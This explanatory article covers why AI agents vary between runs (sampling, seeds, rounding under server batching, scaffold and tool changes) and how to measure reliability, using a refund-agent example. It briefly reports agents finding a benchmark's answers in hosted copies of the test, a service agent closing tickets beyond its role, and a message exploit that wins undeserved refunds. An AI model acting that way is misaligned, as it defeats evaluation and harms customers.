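# Why AI agents behave unpredictably, and how to understand, limit and undo what they do

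## What makes an AI agent unpredictable: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers. Agents are unpredictable in two ways that people often confuse. An agent can take different actions when given the same request again, and it can finish a task in a way that the people who set it up did not anticipate. Both matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may be able to make a payment or delete a file.

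The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's describes language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The disagreement matters in practice. The paper cites a user study by Shome and colleagues in which some people hesitated to send an agent a prompt because they could not tell how far it would go.

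### From tokens to tool calls

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A small program called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The decoder often picks by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, which is one of several reasons why runs differ.

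Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a miniature case from customer service. A customer has asked for a refund, and the vocabulary has only four entries, each standing for a whole action. The model gives a score of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to escalating the case to a person, 1.0 to asking a question and −1.0 to refusing. The probability of entry $i$ with score $z_i$ is

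$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which comes to about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The numbers are invented, but they make a useful point: a clear favourite does not give repeatable behaviour. If the decoder draws at random, the chance that two runs start with the same action is the sum of the squared probabilities, about 47%. More often than not, the two runs part at the first step.

To get from text to action, an agent needs a second program around the model, called the scaffold or harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

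1. The scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will receive.
2. The model produces an output, token by token.
3. If the output is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it is a tool call, meaning a request in a set format to use some piece of software, the scaffold carries it out.
4. The scaffold appends the result to the context and runs the model again.

A single turn can repeat this loop hundreds of times. The user types only a small part of the context. In Codex, the context also includes standing instructions, a list of available tools, the current permissions and the agent's working folder. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. Two requests that look identical to the user can therefore reach the model as different inputs. For this reason, "non-deterministic" here means able to give different results for what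 *looks to the user* like the same input.

One complete attempt at a task is a run, and the full sequence of what went in and out during it is the trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat a trajectory of $K$ steps as a single sequence in order of time,

$$(C,\; G_1, R_1,\; \ldots,\; G_K, R_K)$$

where $C$ is the opening context, each $G$ is text that the model generated and each $R$ is what the tools returned. Everything to the left of a given $G$ influences it, so an early difference carries forward. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives some evidence of this: *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares ten runs of each of 100 tasks on four models, and the tasks that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences of actions (a rank correlation of 0.51). Part of that is arithmetic, since a longer sequence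 has more places in which to differ.

The outcome is separate from the trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. An agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### Two runs of a customer-service agent

For example, an online shop might use an agent with four tools that let it look up an order, issue a refund, issue a store credit, and escalate a case to an employee. The shop's instructions tell it to refund items that arrive broken, up to 30 days after delivery. A customer writes that order A173, a $60 kettle, arrived cracked, and asks for the money back.

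In one run, the model's first output is a call to `lookup_order` with the number A173. The database returns a delivery date of nine days ago and a price of $60. The model's next output is a call to `issue_refund` for $60, and its last is a message telling the customer the money is on its way.

In another run on the same message, the model's first output is a call to `escalate_case` with the reason "refund dispute". The scaffold puts the case in a queue, and the customer reads that somebody will reply within two days.

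Both first outputs begin with the same characters because every tool call has the same format. They first differ at the token where the tool's name starts. In a chat, a different token might have changed only the wording. Here, it determines whether the customer has the $60 back or is still waiting.

### Variation, surprise and harm

The two kettle runs show variation, which means that runs on the same request differ. Surprise means that the agent does something the people responsible for it did not foresee, and even a perfectly repeatable agent can do that every time. The shop's agent could fall into any of four cells, depending on whether its runs vary and whether what it does surprises those people.

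| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable** | Every cracked kettle inside the 30 days gets a lookup and then a refund. | Every customer who asks after the 30 days gets a store credit for the full price, because the instructions limit refunds and are silent on credits. |
| **Varying** | For a late parcel the shop allows either a refund of the postage or a small credit, and the agent gives sometimes one, sometimes the other. | In an occasional run the lookup shows an older order by the same customer, and the agent refunds that one too. |

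The rows describe how the agent behaves, which anyone can find out by running the same request many times, while the columns describe what people know about that behavior. Once a supervisor notices the pattern of late credits, that case moves to the expected column, even though the agent hasn't changed. Repeated runs that all agree therefore protect against surprise only if somebody checks what the agent did in them.

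*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that consistency is independent of correctness, since an agent can fail the same way every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add that an agent can be consistent and still pursue goals that conflict with what its user intended.

An agent's unexpected behavior can also come from ordinary software outside the model. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a service agent meant only to draft replies and route cases. During a surge, it starts closing tickets because a fixed rule in the ticketing system marks cases as resolved after certain reply and routing actions. Clients get incomplete service as a result.

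The table does not show whether a behavior is harmful. Some surprises are welcome. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a simulated flight-booking test, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the one the test's designers had in mind. The test counted this as a failure. An agent that always turns away customers who have lost their order number may be repeatable and expected but still harm those customers.

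Much of the variation in agents' behavior is harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. The closing messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, but the agents used their tools in a much more consistent order. The details they passed to the tools varied more than the order did, but this variation was not significantly related to success. Variation in the choice of tools was related to success. When the tool sequence was consistent, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% when it was not.

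That is reassuring about differences in wording, but much less so about the kettle example, where the two runs differ in the way that was associated with failure. It would be a mistake to apply the result about details to payments, because many of Yagubyan's variations were as small as "Alice" versus "alice" in a search, while the details of a refund call include the amount.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) runs 100 simulated customer complaints five times each with three agents and finds only limited variation in the scores for how well the agents handled them. But an agent could get similar scores each time while giving one customer a refund and putting another with the same complaint in a queue.

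Variation between attempts is sometimes useful. Bjarnason and colleagues tested a coding agent that fixed 34.4% of software faults on the first attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five attempts. Automated tests showed which attempts had worked, and the rest could be discarded with little lost beyond computing time. The shop cannot issue five refunds and then choose among them in this way.

Harm depends on both the frequency and the severity of an agent's mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches, where a minor breach counts as 0.25 and a grave one as 1. An agent that makes a minor mistake in 8% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.02, as one that makes a grave mistake in 2%. A shop would hardly treat refunds that are a few cents off and refunds to a stranger's account as equivalent,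 so it helps to keep frequency and severity separate, as they also do. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare, severe failures.

### Rules that someone can read in advance

A conventional refund program would contain a line of code that pays the customer if the item is broken and arrived within 30 days. Anyone with access to the code can read that line and know what the program will do before the first customer writes in. The agent's instructions may contain the same condition, but as text that makes some tokens more probable and others less, not as a rule that the computer executes.

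Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, draw the same contrast. Autonomous systems have existed for a long time, but they followed a known set of rules. Agents built on language models can handle looser goals over longer periods, which makes it hard to predict the series of actions an agent will take to reach its goal.

Conventional software can be unpredictable too. The same researchers recall the flash crash of 2010, when interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. Nobody foresaw what the programs would do together, even though their rules were readable. An agent is also only partly a language model, because its scaffold and tools are conventional software. The shop can therefore program the refund tool to reject any amount over $100, and that limit holds whatever tokens the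 model produces, though it would not stop two refunds of $60.

### Degrees of autonomy

How much harm any of this does depends on how far the agent can get before a person steps in. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the role left to the user. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for operating undersea equipment remotely. In the shop, the user in this sense is an employee, since the customer has no control over the agent.

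| Level | The employee's role | What happens to the cracked kettle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee handles the case and has the agent find the order or suggest a reply. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work, and the employee can take over any step. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the employee whether this customer should get a credit as well. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything up to the refund, then waits for a yes or no. |
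| 5 | Observer | The agent pays. The employee can read the log and switch the agent off. |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that runs all day without supervision is highly autonomous, even if its only tool is a calculator and it can do almost no harm. The shop could also set different levels for different tasks, letting the agent look up orders unattended but requiring an employee's approval for refunds.

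### Understanding, controlling and reversing

Someone who runs such an agent has three practical aims. The first is to understand what it did. If the customer with the cracked kettle complains about the two-day wait, the employee has to work out why the agent escalated the case. That requires the context the model received, the tool calls it produced and the results that came back, because the closing message will not include the reason.

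The second aim is control, which means deciding in advance what the agent may do and when a person steps in. The Government of Canada's version, which it calls "bounded autonomy", sets tight limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope.

The third is to reverse what went wrong, which the Canadian guide covers under "recoverability". People should be able to pause or stop an agent and quickly return the system to a safe state, using a log that the agent cannot alter. When an action cannot be fully undone, the guide recommends previews and human approval beforehand, and ways to correct the result afterwards. The shop's tools differ greatly in how easily their effects can be undone. An employee can take an escalated case out of the queue in seconds, and can cancel a store credit that the customer has not yet spent. Once a refund has reached the customer's bank account, offsetting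 it requires a new charge, which the customer may dispute.

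## Why identical requests get different answers, and how to make them repeat

The customer with the cracked kettle got the $60 back in one run and was left waiting in a queue in another. The random draw of tokens is the best-known reason for such a difference, but switching it off often doesn't make an agent repeat itself. Hydari and Iqbal sort the causes by the layer where variation enters: the draw itself, the arithmetic on the server, the assembly of the context, the logic of the scaffold, and the tools with the live data behind them. A remedy at one layer does nothing at the others, so fixing the random numbers will not keep a row in the order database from changing.

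### Sampling, temperature and seeds

Engineers call the formula that turns scores into probabilities the softmax. In practice it has one more ingredient, the temperature $T$, which divides every score first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal's refund example gives four actions scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and calculates their probabilities at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature doubles every score, which squares every exponential and makes the top-scoring action more likely. A higher temperature brings the four probabilities closer together.

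| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Refuse | Chance that two runs start alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% |

The formula can't use a temperature of zero, because it would have to divide by zero. Software that accepts the setting normally picks the highest-scoring token every time instead, which is called greedy decoding. The shop's agent would then always begin by looking up the order. Greedy decoding can reduce quality, because picking the best token at each step may produce repetitive text.

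Two milder settings trim the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the agent in the example looks up the order 76% of the time and escalates 24% of the time. Top-p keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, p. With p = 0.9, it keeps three tokens and drops only the refusal. With either setting, the decoder still draws at random from the remaining tokens.

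Random draws can be repeated because they come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. To choose an action, the decoder divides the range from 0 to 1 among the four actions according to their probabilities. Looking up the order takes 0 to 0.637, escalating takes 0.637 to 0.839, asking a question takes 0.839 to 0.981, and refusing takes the rest. A draw of 0.70 therefore selects escalation. With the same seed, the next run also draws 0.70 and escalates.

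This extends to a whole answer, one token at a time. If two runs have the same model weights, context and generator state, they compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and append the same token, so their contexts still match at the next step. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, gives both the same seed and checks that their outputs agree. One extra word in the context or one extra draw from the generator can make the runs diverge. So can a tiny change in the probabilities, if the draw falls near a boundary. For example, a draw of 0.6369 selects a lookup when the boundary is at 0.637, but an escalation if the boundary moves to 0.6368.

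When SGLang and vLLM, two open-source engines for serving language models, handle many requests at once, a standard sampling function can give a request different random numbers depending on what else is running. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a replacement that computes the random noise from each request's own seed, so the same input and seed always give the same draw, at any temperature.

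Customers of a hosted model have less control. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* (2023) promises only a "best effort" at repeating a seeded answer. Each response includes a code, the system fingerprint, which changes when OpenAI alters the configuration of its servers, perhaps a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, the outputs will "mostly be identical". Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then, and that longer answers generally vary more. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* (2025), a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated it in one interface and omitted it from another.

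The remaining differences come from the way servers carry out a model's calculations. OpenAI attributes them to "the inherent non-determinism of our models", which explains little, because a model with fixed weights is a fixed series of calculations.

### Rounding and server load

Computers store most numbers with a limited count of significant digits and round off whatever does not fit. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1,250. The order of additions then matters:

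$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, the 0.1 is lost when it is added to a 21-digit number. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), in which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab trace why models' outputs vary at temperature zero. They also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

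Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds much more coarsely than 32-bit formats do. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again. A 32-bit format gives the same total in both orders.

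None of this explains why the order would change between two identical requests. The usual explanation, which Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reject for language models, is that a graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of calculations in parallel threads and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. They point out that a GPU can run the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and produce results identical to the last bit, even though it uses both rounding and parallel threads. The order in which threads finish affects a sum only if the program lets each thread add to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the calculation that takes a model from context to scores typically contains no such step. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return exactly the same answers.

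But the set of requests does change, because a server keeps its GPU busy by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and requests join and leave the batch between one token and the next. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide their work according to the batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four numbers on a GPU with two processing units. If a request is alone, the kernel splits its sum between both units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three more requests arrive, each unit can take whole requests, and the same sum is computed as ((a + b) + c) + d. Because each addition is rounded, the two results can differ in their last digits.

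The kettle customer's request can therefore get a different answer at a busy hour than at a quiet one, even when nothing is drawn at random and no text leaks in from other customers. A server is batch-invariant if a request's output does not depend on which other requests share its batch, and most servers are not. Thinking Machines Lab calls changing load the primary reason that nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero.

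Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with openly available weights, at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers used kernels that keep the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical.

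That is strong evidence for the explanation, because changing only the kernels removed all the variation, but it comes from one prompt and one model. LMSYS found the same pattern on a smaller model in several harder tests, some of them mixing long and short prompts in one batch. In 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs where there should have been one, and the deterministic mode always produced one.

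### When a rounding error changes the answer

A change in the last digits alters a greedy choice only if two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that word.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities instead of the finished text. They ran each test prompt 50 times in each configuration, alongside other prompts, on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Yet the underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere. The softmax accounts for the difference. At temperature 1, if one score changes slightly and the others stay put, its probability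 changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1 - p_i)$$

which is largest at one half and close to zero at either end. In the refund example, an error of 0.01 in the score for looking up the order moves its probability by about 0.23 percentage points. The same error in the score for refusing moves that probability by only 0.02 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that an engineer could therefore estimate how exposed an answer is from a single run, by checking how many of its tokens were close calls.

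For most tokens, the model's first choice is clearly ahead of its second, but a long answer can contain many near-ties. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 350 requests processed one at a time with answers to the same requests processed in shifting batches, with 512 tokens of output each. Usually, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched to the end. After the first difference, the two versions of most answers had almost nothing in common, because every later token followed from a different context.

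Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are affected most. Yuan and colleagues tested four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, all with greedy decoding. For one reasoning model on a set of maths problems, over 90% of the answers diverged at some point when it ran in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. On a harder set, its success rate also varied, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

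Yuan and colleagues' explanation differs from that of He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, who quote a sentence that appears in the Yuan paper as an example of the parallel-thread account they reject. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues are valid whichever explanation is right, because they deliberately changed the hardware and the batch size, which can alter the arithmetic without any race between threads.

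Studies still disagree about how batch size affects variation. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, using a single GPU and batches of 2 to 16. Yuan and colleagues saw more in smaller batches, using two or four GPUs and batches of 8 to 32. Because the setups differed, both results may be right for their own setups, but they don't support a general rule about which batch sizes produce less variation.

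Higher precision is one remedy. Yuan and colleagues report that running everything in 32 bits takes twice the memory and time of BF16. They propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation and keeps divergence below 3.4%. Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller, so they change the result less often when two options are nearly tied, but guaranteeing identical answers requires adding the numbers in a fixed order.

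Server load alone can change a model's final answer. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load, with greedy decoding and SGLang's normal settings. With Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Most of the variation was in wording or working, but about one in forty of Qwen3-30B's final answers changed with the load.

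### What repeatable serving costs

Batch-invariant kernels lose speed because they always divide the work the same way, even when another way would suit the batch better. To sum four numbers, such a kernel always computes (a + b) + (c + d), even when the server is busy and the split is a wasted step. The same problem arises in attention, the part of the calculation that draws on all the earlier tokens. Ordinary kernels cut a long context into however many pieces will keep the GPU occupied. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the size of a piece, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

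In their test of 1,000 short answers on one GPU, vLLM took 26 seconds with its normal settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds once that version had an improved attention kernel. Later that month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

An average hides what happens on a shared server. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When just one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server write tokens the fast way and check them afterwards:

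1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in ordinary, shifting batches.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a batch of fixed shape, where the additions always happen in the same order. This is cheap, because a model can process tokens that already exist in parallel.
3. It releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch it keeps the recomputed token, discards the rest and carries on from there.

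Only requests for repeatable output go through the check. In the eleven-request test, the server maintained 911 tokens per second. In a separate trial, more than half of the requests finished without anything being discarded.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, instead keeps the batch size fixed, because most fast kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in fixed-size batches (256 places in their tests), filling empty places with dummy tokens. It delivered 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The design suits bulk jobs. With a single active request, almost all the work is padding, and CoRun performed worse than vLLM's mode once the batch had more than 64 places.

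Detent is the general solution that adds the least latency so far. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually, and that much of the variation comes from the engine switching between kernels, or between settings of one kernel, as the batch changes. Detent analyzes the code that chooses kernels and settings, finds the smallest set of values through which the batch can affect that choice, and holds those values constant from before serving starts. For the attention step in Llama-3.1-70B, three values are enough. With settings tuned to the load, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal latency per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes.

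The widest gaps between Detent and the built-in modes overstate the difference, because they come from tests in which the slower engine's queue kept growing. When each engine ran at a load it could sustain, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases that Xin and colleagues single out. They also compared Detent with their own adaptation of LLM-42, which was slower for live traffic even when only 2% of its requests had to be repeatable. It was slightly faster than Detent on bulk jobs with long documents if no more than a fifth of requests had to be repeatable.

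Detent can slow down when the traffic changes. When a server with settings tuned for chat received long documents instead, it took up to 4.17 times as long as it would have with the right settings. Detent's guarantee holds only within one deployment, with the same model, hardware and settings. CoRun's guarantee has much the same limits, so moving an agent to a newer GPU can change its answers under either design.

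Teams that run an open-weight model on their own servers can turn on a built-in batch-invariant mode, although vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes that engine's version as beta and lists the models on which it has passed tests. Teams that use a hosted model depend on what the provider offers.

### What changes outside the model

Even a perfectly repeatable server gives the same answer only when it receives the same context, and much of an agent's context comes from the scaffold, not the customer. The table applies Hydari and Iqbal's outer layers to the shop and adds a separate row for model changes.

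| Where variation enters | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A search of the shop's policies returns this year's refund page in one run and last year's in another. | Save the whole assembled context, including retrieved documents, memory and the list of tools, and reuse it. |
| Scaffold | The order lookup times out. One run tries again and another escalates the case. | Fix the version of the scaffold and its rules, and simulate the timeout in tests. |
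| Tools and data | The database lists the parcel as "in transit" in the morning and "delivered" in the afternoon. | Test against a snapshot of the database, or feed the agent recorded tool results. |
| Model version | The provider puts a new model behind the same name. | Request a pinned version, and log which one answered. |

Some of this variation is correct. If a customer writes on the 30th day after delivery and again on the 31st, the agent ought to answer differently. Snapshots and recorded results therefore belong in tests, where an engineer wants to know whether a new instruction changed the agent's behavior and needs everything else to stay the same.

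A recording of tool results is useful only while the agent makes the calls it contains. If the original run began with a lookup and the new one begins with an escalation, the recording has no response for the escalation, and the engineer has to write a stand-in for the ticketing system. Hydari and Iqbal also warn that a repeatable test does not show that the live agent will be repeatable.

Changes to the model are harder to control because the business using it may never hear of them. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS* that providers may silently put a new or retrained version behind an existing name. Pinning a version keeps the weights the same, but the provider can still change the servers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* therefore tells developers to watch the system fingerprint, because the same request can produce different outputs when the fingerprint changes.

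An engineer who has saved the contexts can usually find the layer responsible by elimination. If the contexts of two runs already differed before their outputs first diverged, the cause is in the scaffold, the tools or the data. If the contexts match and the temperature was above zero, the most likely cause is the random draw, which the engineer can test by repeating both runs with the same seed. If the contexts match and decoding was greedy, the remaining possible causes are the server and a changed model.

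### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue against making answers repeat, because a language model is a probability distribution over answers and reducing it to one answer per prompt hides what it might do. They report that single deterministic runs miss rare but dangerous outputs and make models look more reliable than they are. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and take a vote also get worse if every sample has to be the same.

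In the refund example, a tester who runs the request 1,000 times with greedy decoding will see 1,000 lookups. If the shop deploys the agent at temperature 1, however, about one customer in fifty will get a refusal as the first response. A hundred test runs at temperature 1 would have had roughly an 85% chance of producing at least one refusal.

That is a good argument against testing an agent only with greedy decoding. It is a much weaker argument against batch-invariant serving, which works just as well with random draws. vLLM's sample code for its batch-invariant mode sets a temperature of 0.7 and a seed. A tester can run seeds 1 to 1,000 to see how the agent's behavior varies, then rerun a seed that produced a refusal as often as needed to find out why.

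Rounding noise isn't a good substitute for sampling either. The 992 to 8 split in the Feynman test reflects which batches the requests happened to land in, not the probability the model assigned to each phrase. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variability to reflect the model's real uncertainty "rather than uncontrolled numeric noise", which puts them closer to Thinking Machines Lab on this point than their paper's title suggests.

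Their point that determinism makes a known exploit reliable also applies to the live agent. If the shop gave every request the same seed, a message that once got an undeserved refund from the agent would work again whenever the rest of the context matched. Using a new seed for each request and logging it avoids this and keeps each run repeatable, although an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed.

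The better reason to leave determinism off is that many uses don't need it. Gond and colleagues expect only a small fraction of requests to require it, such as evaluations, safety audits and regression tests, while creative work benefits from variety. This argument was persuasive when one request could halve the speed of a whole batch, but it is weaker when the overhead is 4% to 17%.

### Correctness and reworded requests

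Making answers repeatable does not make them correct. In the maths test by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B gave word-for-word identical answers at every load when SGLang ran in deterministic mode, but it got the same 84 problems wrong each time and scored 93.63%. In normal mode, it scored between 93.71% and 94.01%.

Repeatability also does not carry over to a reworded request. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism, which batch-invariant serving provides, means that identical inputs give identical outputs. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same even if single answers vary. Semantic stability means that the meaning or result stays the same when a request is repeated or slightly altered. When Joshi and colleagues reworded or reordered prompts on which models had looked perfectly reliable, they found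 a substantial chance of failure.

Semantic stability matters most for the shop, because two customers hardly ever produce the same context. Even when they have the same complaint, their names and order numbers differ. If one writes that the kettle arrived "cracked" and another that it came "broken", the model computes a different set of scores for each. A batch-invariant server will repeat its answer to each customer whenever the same request is sent again, but it may still refund one and put the other in a queue.

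## Measuring how much an agent varies

One test run can't show the shop how often its agent refunds one cracked kettle and puts another in a queue. For that, the shop has to run the agent many times on requests whose right result it already knows:

1. Fix a set of tasks. Each task might consist of a customer's message, a copy of the order database, and a description of what the database should contain afterwards.
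2. Run the agent several times on every task, always from the same starting point and with the same model, instructions and scaffold.
3. Score the outcome of each run. For the kettle, a run succeeds if the database ends up with exactly one refund of $60 on order A173.
4. Compare the trajectories and costs of the runs on each task.
5. Do it all again with the requests reworded.
6. Do it again with faults injected into the tools, such as an order lookup that times out.

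Flaws in the tasks can matter more than any variation found by repeating them. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, but left out 24 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Their other test, GAIA, has 165 questions that require skills such as browsing the web and reading files. According to the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents could find GAIA's answers in an input file or on sites that host copies of the test. The team has since blocked access to both.

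A run that never finishes is a different problem from a run that finishes wrongly, so scoring needs to distinguish the two. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems, and reports five runs on each of six tests. Three tests ended the same way every time. In two others, a single run stopped with an error. Whenever runs of the same test reached a verdict, the verdicts agreed, so most of the variation was in whether the agent finished. A coarse score can also hide variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a scorer that gave different trajectories the same score, so steady scores across repeat runs didn't show that the agent itself was steady.

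### Pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$, and its runs are independent. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

A test's overall pass@k and pass^k scores are averages over its tasks. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run the agent five times and keep an attempt that works. Pass^k is closer to what the shop needs, because five customers with the same complaint amount to five runs, and all five should get the right result.

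Rabanser and colleagues add a score for outcome consistency. With $T$ tasks and a success rate of $p_t$ on task $t$, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if every run ends the same way, and 0 if half the runs succeed and half fail.

Two agents with the same success rate can get very different scores:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Always solves the same eight tasks in ten | Succeeds four times in five on every task |
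| Pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The steady agent is much easier to manage, because the shop can find the two kinds of request that always fail and send them to an employee. The shop can't do this with the erratic agent, because no kind of request always fails. Retrying a failed request would nearly always work, but the shop would first need a way to detect the failure.

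In practice $p$ is unknown, and the shop has only $c$ successes in $N$ runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the standard estimates for a single task:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $N$, so the second formula is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If the agent refunds the kettle correctly in eight runs out of ten, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so pass^5 is 22%. Raising the success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33% instead. On average, this simpler estimate is too high because it can count the same successful run more than once.

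Estimating before averaging also matters. Raising the steady agent's overall 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, when the right answer is 80%.

In an early version of the paper, a mistake in the formula for the consistency score gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so consistency figures quoted from that preprint aren't comparable with current ones. The corrected formula describes only the observed runs, and with few runs it overstates the agent's consistency. With five runs per task, the erratic agent will score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run will score about 0.2 instead of 0.

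### 60,000 attempts to fix software

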